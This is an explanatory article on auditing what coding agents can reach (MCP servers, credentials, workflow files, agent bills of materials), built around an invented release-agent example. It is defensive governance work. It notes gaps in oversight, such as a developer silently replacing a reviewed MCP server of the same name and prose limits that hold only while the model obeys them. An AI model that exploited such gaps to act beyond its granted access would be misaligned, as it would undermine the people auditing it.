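# Tracing AI agents' access to tools, data and credentials in software delivery

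## Agents, their access and what assurance means in software delivery

A software delivery pipeline is the series of steps that turns a change in source code into software that other people can install. It starts in a repository, which is a shared store of the code and its history. Developers call each saved change a commit. Someone who wants to change the code opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of commits, and colleagues review it. An automated service then builds the software and runs the tests. If the tests pass and an authorized person approves, the pipeline releases the result, for instance as a package on a public registry from which other projects download it. The automated steps are called CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery.

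For some years, language models were used in software delivery only in the code editor, where they suggested the next line or block. Coding agents, which spread in 2025, reach beyond it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop to fulfil a goal and has access to tools. A program around the model, called the harness, sends it the task. The harness searches the model's reply for requests to use a tool, carries them out (asking a person first if the tool is sensitive) and sends the results back to the model with the full exchange so far. This repeats until a reply marks the task as finished.

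Agents can work at nearly every stage of the software delivery pipeline. An agent can search a repository, edit files, compile the code, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, then open a pull request with its own summary of the change. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces of agents on GitHub and estimated that between 22.20 and 28.66 percent of 128,018 projects had adopted them. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026) sampled newly created projects and found that agents were ubiquitous and had built a large proportion of the projects almost entirely. It also found that a significant amount of agent activity still escaped detection.

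Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, describes an arrangement in which agents write most of the code, people keep the authority to release it, and the only records are the ones the platform ordinarily keeps. Anyone who later wants to know the conditions under which a release came about, including what the agent could access at the time, has to work from those records.

### Tool calls, data sources, credentials and MCP

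A tool call is structured text. The model writes a tool's name, such as `create_pull_request`, with arguments for the repository, branch and title, and the harness runs the matching function. The model can act only through these calls, so what an agent can do depends on the harness and its surroundings and cannot be determined from the model. Some agents have little more than a shell, the command line of the machine they run on, but through it they can reach every program and file available to the account that runs them.

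A data source is anything the agent reads, such as source files, a database, a search engine or an issue tracker (where a team keeps its bug reports and requests). The harness adds whatever the agent reads to the text from which the model chooses its next action, so even read-only access can affect what the agent does.

A credential is a secret, such as a password, an API key or an access token, that a service accepts as proof that the caller may make a request. Its scope is the set of operations and resources it allows, for example reading the issues in one project.

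Many agents get their more elaborate tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting language models to outside systems. The main development kits have close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the announcement of the protocol's current revision, dated 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out three roles. The host is the application the user runs, here the agent's harness. The host creates clients, and each client connects to exactly one server. A server offers tools, data or prompt templates, and can be a process on the same machine or a service at a remote address.

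The client mainly uses two requests, `tools/list` and `tools/call`. The first lists a server's tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its arguments. The host passes these to the model. When the model requests a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, the server performs the operation, and the result goes back to the model.

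Several rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) make an agent's tools harder to audit. The list of tools may change over time or differ with the client's credential, since a server can return only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. Two servers can each offer a tool called `search`, and server names need not be unique either, so a record that an agent has the `search` tool does not establish which tool it has. Clients must also treat a tool's annotations, the optional properties that describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This is because tools amount to arbitrary code execution, according to the protocol's overview page, which also acknowledges that the protocol cannot itself enforce consent or control.

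The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers only part of how an agent's credentials are handled. Under its *Authorization* (2026), authorization is optional, and a server that runs as a local process takes its credentials from the environment, which in practice means variables that somebody set on that machine. A remote server may require an access token from the client. It must accept only tokens issued for itself, so it will normally need a second credential for the code host or database behind it. The MCP specification doesn't cover how the server authenticates to those systems, as Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) points out. An auditor could therefore read every message between client and server and still not learn whose rights the agent used in the code host or database.

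### Bindings

A binding is a link that lets a given agent use a given tool, data source or credential. Written down as a record it has six parts:

- the agent;
- the resource, meaning the tool or data source it can use;
- the credential with which it gains entry, if there is one;
- the scope of that access;
- the version of the resource;
- the conditions of use, such as what starts a run, on which machine, and whether a person has to approve each call.

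Changing one part of an agent's access, such as the conditions on its use, can greatly change the risk. A token that publishes packages poses a different risk in an automated job that runs only after the tests pass than on a laptop where the agent can use it at any time. Conditions can also differ between tools within a single agent. Robbes and colleagues describe harnesses in which a developer allows every use of one tool, approves another case by case and forbids a third.

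In this invented example, a small team maintains an open-source library and uses a release agent. The agent reads the team's issue tracker to find out what the next version should contain, opens pull requests through an MCP server, and publishes the finished package with a registry token. One developer also runs the same agent on a laptop to draft changes and has added a web search server for it. That server's configuration exists only in the developer's home directory.

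| Resource | Credential | Scope | Version | Conditions of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue tracker | Token of a service account | Read the issues of one project | None stated | Every run |
| Code host, through a remote MCP server | Token for the server, plus the server's own credential for the code host | Open pull requests in one repository | Whatever the address serves that day | Every run; a person merges |
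| Package registry | Publishing token that a maintainer created | Every package in the maintainer's account | One exact client version | Automated runs only, after the tests pass |
| Search server, on the laptop | API key in the developer's environment | Unknown | Latest at each start | Only that developer's runs |

The agent is the same in all four rows, but what it can reach differs between the automated job and the laptop. A colleague who reviews the repository will find at most the first three bindings. If the agent on the laptop picks a library because of a page that the search server returned, the pull request will look like any other.

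A list of installed packages, the usual software inventory, doesn't close this gap. On the machine that runs the automated job, it would show the harness, a Git client and the registry's client library, each with a version number. The issue tracker and the pull-request server are remote services, so they need nothing installed on that machine. The registry token is a secret, not a package, and its excessive scope (every package in the account, for an agent that publishes one) is set at the registry. The search server is on another computer, and even if it were on this one, the list would not show whether the agent can call it, with which key, or under what conditions. In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, Koch (2026) notes that engineering with AI depends on models, agent runtimes, skills (packaged instructions that an agent can load), tools, retrieval sources, sandboxes, evaluators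 and external services, as well as on software components. Koch therefore wants an inventory for each agent run, with every item marked as declared, inferred, verified or unresolved.

Azarang notes that conventional records are enough if a team fixes the model version, keeps the instructions in the repository, uses only static tools and retrieves nothing at run time. Nothing that shapes the agent's behaviour can then vary separately from the source code, so identifying the source identifies the rest, and Azarang predicts no advantage from anything more elaborate. The release agent doesn't meet these conditions, because two of its resources are remote services that other people can change and a third updates itself.

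### Digests, pinning and attestations

The version part of a binding needs a digest as well as a version number or name. People maintain these labels by convention, and the content can change while its label stays the same. A digest is a short value that a program computes from the content. The common SHA-256 function turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually printed as 64 characters. Changing a single byte gives a different value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same digest. Two parties can therefore check that they hold the same file by comparing digests, without trusting each other's labels.

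Labels are often inaccurate or incomplete. Azarang cites a measurement showing that 40.87 percent of changes to model weights on the largest registry of AI models appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation. In one delivery system that Azarang examined, every digest in the release manifest was correct, but the human-readable release identity had been wrong for twelve releases in a row.

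Pinning means fixing a reference to one exact version, ideally by digest. If the team's job downloads the "latest" registry client, it gets whatever the publisher uploaded most recently. Specifying a digest ensures that the job gets that exact file or an error. Pinning works for content that the team can fetch and hash, but it does much less for the remote pull-request server, because the operator can replace the program behind the address at any time and the team has no copy of either version.

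An attestation is a signed statement about how an artifact was produced, tied to the artifact's digest. The signature shows who made the statement, and the digest shows which file it concerns. SLSA, a widely used framework for supply-chain security, specifies one such statement. According to Koch's summary, it records the artifact, the system that built it, the build definition, the parameters and the dependencies. The in-toto framework covers signed claims about other steps in the chain. For the team's library, an attestation could show that a particular build service made this package from that commit. It would not cover the search server, because the agent had used the server before the commit existed.

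### Provenance, traceability and assurance

The build attestation records provenance, which is where a thing came from. Traceability is how things relate to one another. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, the international standard for software life cycle processes, defines it, as quoted by Azarang, as the degree to which "a relationship can be established" between two or more entities, especially where one precedes and leads to the other. Its examples are requirements, system elements, verifications and tasks. A new edition of the standard replaced the 2017 one on 29 April 2026 (ISS, *ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207:2026*, 2026). For the release agent, a traceable release is one where an auditor can follow the links from the issue to the agent run, then to the pull request and the published package. Because traceability is a matter of degree, some of those links can be present and others missing.

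Both everyday usage and the standards blur the distinction between provenance and traceability. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2017), the field's consolidated vocabulary, defines "traceable" as having components whose origin can be determined, which is provenance. One of its three senses of "traceability", however, is the degree to which each element establishes its reason for existing. That sense is closer to justification, and Azarang builds on it with a ladder that runs from provenance through traceability to justifiability.

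Assurance concerns whether the evidence justifies a claim. Koch describes the problem as shifting from whether an agent can produce an output to whether a team is justified in acting on claims about that output. Good provenance and traceability are not enough to establish that justification. For example, a correct test may belong to the wrong commit, or an authentic signed approval may refer to an earlier version of the artifact. Azarang reports that an agent-run pipeline with both an evaluation suite and a blocking check let a release through based on fourteen evidence records, even though the field that should have identified what had been evaluated was empty in all of them. The team fixed the wiring error that caused this within the week, but none of the pipeline's own checks had flagged it.

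Suppose the team now states that the agent used only approved tools to prepare version 2.4 of the library. This is an assurance claim. The package's attestation is genuine but almost irrelevant to this claim, which would need evidence about the bindings.

### What an auditor asks of each binding

Azarang notes that under auditing standards, asking people is weak evidence that should be combined with inspection or with repeating the work. The questions below should therefore be answered with records wherever records exist.

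1. Is the binding declared? A declaration is a written, readable statement of the binding, whether in configuration, code, a workflow file or an inventory. The search server has one, in a place where no reviewer will look.
2. Is the list complete? The three bindings visible from the repository could each be in perfect order and the answer would still be no.
3. Is the declaration true? The team may have written "opens pull requests in one repository" while the server's own credential allows a good deal more. Verification means checking the statement against something other than itself.
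4. Is the resource still the one that somebody reviewed? For the remote server, the same address proves little.
5. Whose authority does the agent use? Azarang quotes a design principle from NIST, the US standards agency, on tracing security-relevant actions to the entity on whose behalf they happen. When the release agent publishes, the registry sees a maintainer's token, and that maintainer may have been asleep.
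6. Did anything record the use? A binding shows what the agent could have done. Whether it called the search server while preparing version 2.4 is a separate fact, and if no log holds it, the auditor can neither confirm the team's claim nor refute it.

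## Where a project states what an agent can reach

MCP standardizes the messages between an agent's harness and its servers, but not where the harness keeps its list of servers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software libraries. A JavaScript project lists its libraries in `package.json` because the package manager requires that file, so any scanner can find the list there. There is no equivalent file for an agent's access. Developers record bindings in the repository, their home directories, the agent's source code, workflow files and accounts on hosted services. Each of these places can hold only some of a binding's six parts (agent, resource, credential, scope, version and conditions).

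### MCP configuration files

The search server on the developer's laptop would need an entry like this one, written for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "search": {
      "type": "stdio",
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "web-search-server@latest"],
      "env": { "SEARCH_API_KEY": "${SEARCH_API_KEY}" }
    }
  }
}
```

The developer chose the name `search`. The type `stdio` means the server is a process on the same machine. `npx` downloads a JavaScript package and runs it, `-y` skips the confirmation prompt, and `@latest` selects the newest version. The `env` field sets a variable for the server, and Claude Code fills in the value from the developer's environment, so the key is not stored in the file. An entry for a remote server has a `url` instead of a command, often with a `headers` field for a token.

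This identifies the resource and names the credential. It could also identify the version if the developer replaced `latest` with an exact number, but a remote server's entry has only an address, with no version. The key's scope is missing. For remote servers that use OAuth, the common standard for granting access through a browser sign-in, Anthropic's reference documents an `oauth.scopes` field that fixes which scopes Claude Code requests. API keys have no equivalent field.

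The entry doesn't name an agent either, so access depends on which program reads the file. According to VS Code's *MCP configuration reference*, the editor's own format goes in `.vscode/mcp.json`, and a portable format goes in `.mcp.json` at the root of the repository. GitHub's Copilot agent reads the portable file directly. VS Code also forwards the agent the servers in `.vscode/mcp.json`, except those that prompt the user for a secret. Two agents working in the same repository can therefore have different servers.

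The conditions for using a server are mostly set outside the project's configuration file. VS Code's format can restrict a local server to certain folders and internet domains, but only on macOS and Linux. Claude Code asks the user to approve a server from `.mcp.json` in an interactive session. In a non-interactive run, such as an automated pipeline job that calls `claude -p`, it cannot ask, so it loads the same server without approval.

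Most of these agents also read a file in the user's profile. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists `~/.claude.json` for Claude Code, `~/.codex/config.toml` for OpenAI's Codex and `~/.cursor/mcp.json` for Cursor. Each file's location identifies the agent, but only someone with access to the machine can read the file, so someone who reviews only the repository misses any servers declared there. The paper's detector reads only profile files and so misses servers that a project declares.

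The two levels can also define servers with the same name. Claude Code then uses the developer's private definition for the current project if there is one, otherwise the one in `.mcp.json`, and otherwise the developer's general definition. It uses that entry whole and doesn't merge it with the others. A developer can therefore replace the team's reviewed `pull-requests` server with another of the same name without changing the repository. If the endpoints differ, Claude Code warns the developer but not the rest of the team.

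### How 1,723 applications store their server lists

Majeed and colleagues measured how common such files are among open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. They ran 46 searches on GitHub and dropped repositories with fewer than 10 stars or less than 10 KB of content, which left 6,994 candidates. They then used GPT-5 to separate the applications from servers, development kits, documentation and unrelated projects. On 68 repositories they had labelled by hand, GPT-5 identified 19 of the 21 applications and did not misclassify any of the others as applications.

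The final dataset has 1,723 applications. The researchers read 50 of them to develop the categories, and a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, applied these to the rest, using up to 20 relevant files from each. On the hand-labelled applications, 95.8 percent of its configuration labels were correct. The researchers resolved most of the cases it marked "Unsure".

| Where the application keeps its server list | Applications | Share of the 1,687 with a label |
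| --- | --- | --- |
| File only | 1,290 | 76.5% |
| File and database | 148 | 8.8% |
| Database only | 249 | 14.8% |

"Database" includes the local storage of a web browser. Among the applications that use files, 30.7 percent use the most common name, `mcp.json`, and 12.8 percent use `mcp_servers.json`. In about three in ten, the file name doesn't contain "mcp", so a scanner that looks for only one name will miss most of the files.

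The figures cover where an application keeps its list, which is often outside any repository that a team reviews. ChatMCP, one of the applications, keeps its list in a JSON file in its data directory on desktops and phones, and in browser storage on the web. So a reviewer would find a file for at most the 85.2 percent of applications that use one in some way, and probably for well under that share.

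Only 36 applications had no configuration label. Some hard-coded the server's command or address in their source, typically in tutorials and demos. Others took the server as a command-line argument and stored nothing, so the binding existed only while the program ran. The 36 also included some applications whose source the researchers couldn't inspect.

However, popular agents also accept servers on the command line. Claude Code's `--mcp-config` option supplies servers for a single session, and `--strict-mcp-config` makes the agent ignore those in `.mcp.json`. A workflow file that contains the command serves as the declaration, but there may be no declaration if a developer types the command.

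### Agent code, skills and hosted accounts

Teams that build their own agent often pass it a list of tools in code, for instance `Agent(tools=[read_issues, open_pull_request])`. In some ways this is the best declaration so far, because it ties one agent to particular functions, and if those functions are in the same repository, the commit fixes their version. However, the credential is usually in the environment, and its scope isn't specified in the code. Some bindings can exist only in code. For example, Claude Code accepts a server that runs inside the host application only when that application registers it, and skips any entry for such a server in `.mcp.json`.

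A skill's metadata can include a list of allowed tools. The list shows which tools the skill's instructions are meant to use, but not which agent will load the instructions or with what credential. Plugins, which are larger bundles of extensions, can contain MCP servers. Claude Code starts these servers when the user enables the plugin, so they are declared in the plugin's files, not the project's.

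On hosted platforms, the declaration can be an account setting. Users of claude.ai can authorize connectors to services such as Slack, and Claude Code fetches those connectors automatically. In a cloud session, a proxy supplies the authorization the user granted on the website. An organization can also provide servers through managed settings, which take precedence over every definition in the repository. The account can show who authorized a connection and what the organization permits, but a reviewer looking at the repository can't see the resource or the credential.

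### Workflow files and GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, runs jobs that teams describe in workflow files. A workflow file typically specifies what starts a run, which secrets each step receives, and often what the job's GitHub token may do. The agent runs as one of the steps, so the file shows the conditions under which it runs, but its tools depend on the options in that step and on any MCP files it loads.

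*GHAgentCI* (Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues, 2026) traced how projects add agents to workflow files. In the second quarter of 2025, 73.9 percent of workflows that newly gained an agent used a vendor's ready-made action. By the third quarter of 2026, that share had fallen to 42.1 percent, while the share using shell commands had grown to 27.6 percent and the share using GitHub Agentic Workflows had grown from 0.4 to 26.6 percent.

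GitHub Agentic Workflows is the format that declares the most. Each workflow is a Markdown file with a structured header, followed by instructions to the agent in prose. If the release team moved its automated job to this format, the header might look like this:

```yaml
---
on:
  workflow_dispatch:
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
engine: claude
network:
  allowed: [defaults, node]
tools:
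  edit:
  bash: ["npm test"]
  github:
    toolsets: [issues]
    github-token: ${{ secrets.TRACKER_TOKEN }}
mcp-servers:
  pull-requests:
    url: "SERVER-ADDRESS"
    headers:
      Authorization: "Bearer ${{ secrets.PR_SERVER_TOKEN }}"
    allowed: [create_pull_request]
safe-outputs:
  jobs:
    publish:
      description: "Publish the package"
      runs-on: ubuntu-latest
      steps:
        - run: ./scripts/test-and-publish.sh
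          env:
            REGISTRY_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.REGISTRY_TOKEN }}
---
```

GitHub's *Frontmatter* explains most of these fields:

- `on` sets what starts a run, in this case a person who launches it by hand.
- `permissions` sets the scope of the workflow's own GitHub token.
- `engine` selects the coding agent. This header doesn't fix a model.
- `network` lists the groups of internet domains that the agent may contact.
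- `tools` lets the agent edit files, run one shell command and use GitHub's issue tools with the service account's token.
- `mcp-servers` adds the remote server, with a token and a single permitted tool.
- `safe-outputs` lists operations that the agent can request but that other jobs carry out after it finishes. The agent can ask for `publish`, and a separate job then runs the script with the registry token.

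The team then runs a compiler, which turns the Markdown file into an executable workflow called the lock file. As GitHub's *Compilation Process* describes, the compiler checks the header, merges in any imported files, builds the separate jobs and works out their order. It also replaces each action's version label with the hash of an exact commit. GitHub sets permissions per job, so splitting the workflow lets each job have different access. The agent's job can only read. A second job scans the agent's output for threats. If the scan succeeds, a third job starts, and only that job has permission to write to the repository.

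The release agent's pull-request server bypasses this arrangement. The agent calls the server directly during its job, and the server uses its own credential for the code host, which the `permissions` field doesn't affect. If the team switched to the format's built-in pull-request output, it would use GitHub's own token, with the scope written in the lock file.

Ogenrwot and colleagues extracted the engine, model, tools, permitted outputs, secrets, sandbox, network policy and permissions from files in this format. The lock file also has two summary lines at the top. The first has included the configured agent and model since March, a change that GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) describes as helpful to auditors. The second is a manifest that must list secrets and actions, under GitHub's *Safe Update Specification* (2026), and may list other items. In a lock file from Libre-Chip's mirror of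 Z3, a theorem prover, the first line lists Copilot as the agent but no model, and the manifest lists four secrets by name.

Reviewing the lock file is usually better than reviewing the header, because when a workflow imports another file, an imported MCP server overrides one of the same name in the main file. Reuse across projects is also common. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026) found in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* that 108 of 365 projects generated at least one lock file from Markdown in another repository.

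The table compares the places where a binding can appear.

| Place | What it can express | What it usually leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MCP file in the repository | Resource, name of the credential, version of a local package | Agent, scope of an API key, version of a remote server, approval |
| MCP file in the user's profile | The same, plus the agent | Scope, version of a remote server |
| Agent code | Agent, resource, version of the team's own functions, approval steps | Scope of the credential |
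| Ordinary workflow file | Agent, trigger, scope of the job's own token, names of other secrets | Tools that the agent loads from other files, scope of other secrets |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Agent, resources, names of secrets, scope of GitHub's own token, conditions, versions of actions | Scope of other secrets, version of a remote server |
| Skill metadata | Tools the skill is meant to use | Agent, credential, scope, conditions |
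| Hosted settings | Resource, authorizing account, the organization's policy | Version |

### Hard cases

`REGISTRY_TOKEN` appears in the header, so the team has declared that a credential exists, but the name doesn't show who created the token or which packages it covers. The format lets the team attach a description to a secret, but this is optional, and nothing checks the description against the token. With Claude Code's `headersHelper` field, the entry can omit even the secret's name, because the field holds a command that generates the authentication header at connection time.

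If the header had the wildcard `allowed: ["*"]` for the pull-request server, the declaration would remain true whatever tools the server offered, so no check could find it wrong. It would declare a binding to the server but not to any particular tool. A named group such as `toolsets: [issues]` is only a little better, because a reader has to look elsewhere to see what the group contains.

In both interactive and automated runs, a server that changes its tools while connected can notify Claude Code, which then fetches the new list. The `search` entry on the laptop doesn't list the server's tools, so the agent can gain a tool for posting messages without any change to the entry. A list of allowed tool names would block the new tool.

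A project can also state an agent's limits in prose instructions. Khelifi and colleagues reproduce a workflow from the software company Elastic that lists what the agent can and cannot do, including a ban on pushing directly to the repository. This list counts as a declaration, but it doesn't remove any access. The ban is redundant if the agent's job has no permission to push. Otherwise, it is the only obstacle, and it works only as long as the model follows it.

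### Enforced and informative declarations

The Elastic example is an informative declaration, which only influences the people and models that read it. A program applies an enforced declaration, so changing its text changes what the agent can do. A reviewer can tell the two apart by considering whether deleting the line would change the agent's access. Deleting the `allowed` list would let the pull-request server offer the agent more tools, but deleting a secret's description would leave the agent's access unchanged.

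Informative limits are very common. Khelifi and colleagues labelled the prose of 288 workflows by hand and found limits on files, actions or targets in 76.7 percent. They ignored the headers, so the figure doesn't show how many of these limits a program also enforces. In one of their examples, an enforced limit in the header allows at most three labels on an issue, while only the prose specifies which two labels to add. The harness loads the prose at run time, so edits to it take effect without a new lock file. General instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` are informative in the same way. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, audited 50 repositories and found that none had a project-wide system of rules and review for AI contributions.

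Enforcement also depends on the program. Claude Code applies its own list of disabled servers, but another agent that reads the same `.mcp.json` need not. Of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied, 77.2 percent check a user-controlled list of enabled servers or tools, but only 37.2 percent stop for approval before a call. In VS Code, turning on the sandbox for a server makes the editor approve that server's tool calls automatically, so the sandbox replaces manual approval.

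Some lines in a configuration file appear to be enforced but are not. VS Code applies a list of allowed domains only inside a server's own entry and ignores one at the top level of the file. Claude Code withholds certain credentials from remote servers, including `NPM_TOKEN`, a common name for a package registry token. A remote server never receives that token, even if its entry puts the variable in a header.

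The GitHub Agentic Workflows compiler compares the new manifest with the previous one and warns about any secrets or actions that were added. It still compiles the workflow after a warning, and the `--approve` option skips the check, so a secret's presence in the lock file doesn't show that anyone approved it.

With the header above and the laptop's entry in `~/.claude.json`, the release agent's four bindings come out as follows.

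| Resource | Agent | Credential | Scope | Version | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue tracker | Claude, no model stated | `TRACKER_TOKEN` | Not stated | Not stated | A person starts the run |
| Pull-request server | The same | `PR_SERVER_TOKEN`; the server's own credential is missing | One tool; the token's rights are not stated | Not stated | A person starts the run |
| Package registry | A separate job, at the agent's request | `REGISTRY_TOKEN` | Not stated | Not stated | Runs after the agent; the tests are inside the script |
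| Search server | Claude Code, from the file's location | `SEARCH_API_KEY` | Not stated | `latest` | Only on this laptop |

The files identify every resource, but their rows don't include what each token permits. They also omit the rule that a person must merge the pull request, because the team sets that rule at the code host. The team has to get the tokens' scopes from the services that issued them. If the team described `REGISTRY_TOKEN` as "publishes one package", the compiler would accept it, even though the maintainer's token covers every package in the account.

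## Bills of materials for agents

The release agent's access is declared in a workflow file, a file on one developer's laptop and the settings of several services. An agent bill of materials would combine these declarations in one machine-readable inventory. The idea comes from the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components of a software product with their versions, licences and dependencies.

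An SBOM is most useful when someone finds a flaw in a common component. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021 that reached more than 10 million software projects through a hidden dependency. A company that has an SBOM for each product can search them all for the flawed component's name and version. The United States requires SBOMs for software sold to federal agencies. The two main formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security foundation OWASP, are international standards.

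Both formats later added fields for AI models and datasets, CycloneDX in version 1.5 (2023) and SPDX in version 3.0 (2024). People call inventories of models and datasets AI-BOMs or ML-BOMs (for machine learning), and the two terms overlap. A sample record from the SPDX AI Working Group, for a model that classifies the sentiment of a text, lists the model's version, download address, energy use, training settings and F1 score (a measure of accuracy).

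SBOMs and AI-BOMs don't cover what an agent is allowed to do. An SBOM has the same gaps as a list of installed packages, and an AI-BOM adds only a description of the model. As *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) points out, a list of dependencies can show that an agent uses a browser library, but not that it can email outsiders without anyone's approval.

### What CycloneDX and SPDX can express about agents

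Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) is the current edition of the standard and covers version 1.7. Some of its older features already help with agents. CycloneDX has included services since version 1.2, so the remote pull-request server can have an entry even though the team doesn't install it. Version 1.3 let authors mark an inventory as complete, incomplete or unknown, and added name-value pairs for anything the format doesn't otherwise cover.

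OWASP's *AgBOM with CycloneDX*, a draft still in progress, uses these pairs to describe an agent and its tools. In that style, the release agent's issue tracker would look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue-tracker",
  "properties": [
    { "name": "auth", "value": "service account token" },
    { "name": "scope", "value": "read-only" }
  ]
}
```

A separate `dependsOn` list links the agent to the tracker. A person can read this easily, but the names and values are free text. Another author could write `permissions: issues.read` for the same access, and a program comparing the two inventories could not detect the match. The scope is also recorded in the tool's entry rather than on the link between agent and tool, so if a second agent used the tracker with an administrator's token, the author would have to enter the tracker twice.

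CycloneDX 2.0 is meant to add proper support for agents to the format. In the announcement, CycloneDX distinguishes declared behaviour (what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where a person must approve) from observed behaviour (what the delivered system actually does). According to the announcement, CycloneDX plans to release the version in autumn 2026 and expects Ecma's approval in December.

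SPDX is further behind on agents. In January, SPDX (2026) published a first release candidate of version 3.1, for testing only. It extends the format to safety, services, hardware, supply chains and operations. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, reports that relationship types have increased from 59 to 76. Bennet, who co-chairs the group responsible for SPDX's AI and dataset profiles, lists agentic AI security only on the roadmap for the second release candidate. As of 9 September, SPDX had not announced a final version 3.1 in its *News & Announcements*.

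### AgentRiskBOM

Dutta and Moharir designed AgentRiskBOM as a layer on top of the existing formats. It refers to a product's SBOM and AI-BOM for packages and training data, and adds ten groups of typed fields for the agent's authority. The last column shows how they apply to the release agent's automated job.

| Field group | What it records | Release agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment, importance to the business | The library's team; prepares and publishes releases |
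| Model | Provider, model, version, hosting | Claude; version unknown |
| Prompts and policy | Digests of prompts, control of changes, trusted inputs, defences against injected instructions | Digest of the workflow's instructions; text of issues untrusted |
| Tools | Source, protocol, description, permissions, side effects, risk tier | Issue tracker, pull-request server, publishing job |
| Memory and data | Retrieval sources, sensitivity, retention, logging | Issues of one project |
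| Orchestration | Framework, maximum steps, access to code, browser and network, sandbox | One shell command; two groups of internet domains |
| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, highest tool tier, approvals, emergency stop | A person starts the run and merges the pull request |
| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory, trust between agents | Not applicable |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls, retrieval, approvals and memory | Unknown |
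| Provenance | Who or what generated the inventory, commit, time, signature, links to other inventories | Commit of the workflow file; link to the library's SBOM |

An author can mark a field as unknown, as not applicable or as inherited from another inventory. Dutta and Moharir argue that a format that demanded complete disclosure of private prompts or raw credentials would fail in practice. A reviewer can read "not applicable" in the row on other agents as a claim that the release agent doesn't delegate work, and "unknown" in the audit row as a sign that somebody still has to find out. An inventory full of unknowns could still be valid, so a team would need its own rule for which unknowns should stop a release.

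The format grades an agent's autonomy in levels such as A3 and A4, and a tool's risk in tiers such as T4 and T5. Dutta and Moharir prioritize an agent for review if its autonomy is at least A3 and its riskiest tool is at least T4. However, the paper doesn't define the individual steps of either scale, so two teams could grade the same agent differently.

A scoring program combines the two grades with the sensitivity of the data, exposure to outside systems, persistent memory and weak governance, such as missing logs or an overly broad credential. A comparison program classifies the changes between two versions of an inventory, for example as a new tool, a wider permission or a removed approval. A pipeline could run the comparison before each release.

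### What the evaluation measured

Dutta and Moharir wrote inventories for 13 open-source agents, including Aider, OpenHands and AutoGPT. Some write code, some answer questions from retrieved documents and some coordinate several agents. All 13 fitted the format, and for each type of agent they could fill in more than 75 percent of every field group on average. Seven agents met the threshold for priority review. AutoGPT had the highest risk score, 71.0 out of 100, against a mean of 53.5.

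The labels are less dependable than the ranking. A second scoring formula with different weights ranked the agents similarly (a rank correlation of 0.73), but the two formulas gave the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", only 46 percent of the time. The paper therefore recommends using the score to decide what to review first and to notice changes. It also scores how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident. Coding agents scored highest, with a mean of only 34.6 out of 100.

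The AgentRiskBOM paper compares its format with other inventories on 16 things that a format might describe. For each one, a format scores 1 for native coverage, 0.5 for partial coverage and 0 for none.

| Format | Software dependencies | Model metadata | Origin of datasets | 13 others, such as credential scope and approvals | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SBOM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
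| AI-BOM | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| ML-BOM | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| AgentRiskBOM | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13 | 14 |

AgentRiskBOM's lead comes entirely from the 13 dimensions grouped together in the table. On the other three it scores 1.0, half of ML-BOM's score. Two of the 13, a comparison of changes and a forensic readiness score, are functions of AgentRiskBOM's own software rather than facts about an agent. Some of the zeros are also debatable. Existing formats score zero for tool descriptors, but Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, says CycloneDX has fields for a tool's name and version. Chu agrees that CycloneDX has no equivalent for permissions, the most important gap for tracing access.

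The test of AgentRiskBOM on 52 risk scenarios has a similar limitation. The format's developers sorted the scenarios into 14 categories and decided which fields a reviewer would need to notice each risk. For credential misuse, these include the credential's scope, storage and rotation. In this test, which involved no attacks on agents, AgentRiskBOM made all the applicable categories visible, compared with 10.5 percent for an SBOM and 20.9 percent for an AI-BOM. Because the same people chose the risks, the necessary fields and the format, the 100 percent result mainly shows that the format matches their view of the problem.

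To test the comparison program, Dutta and Moharir made up to three random changes to each inventory, 33 in all. They added tools, widened permissions, raised autonomy or switched off logging, and the program classified every change correctly. But they changed only the inventory files, not the agents themselves. The test shows that the program can compare two structured files, which is useful but not very surprising. It doesn't show whether the program would notice if someone widened a real token's permissions. Every change also mattered for review, so the test doesn't measure how many false alarms ordinary edits would cause.

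### Other designs

Chu's Agent Bill of Materials is a conceptual proposal that extends an SBOM to everything that shapes an agent's behaviour at run time. It adds model weights, fine-tuning data, system prompts, initial memory and connected MCP servers. Each server's entry lists its name, version, digest, permissions, signature and last audit date. The proposal requires both the source and a digest of the system prompt, because a version number alone wouldn't show that someone had edited the prompt.

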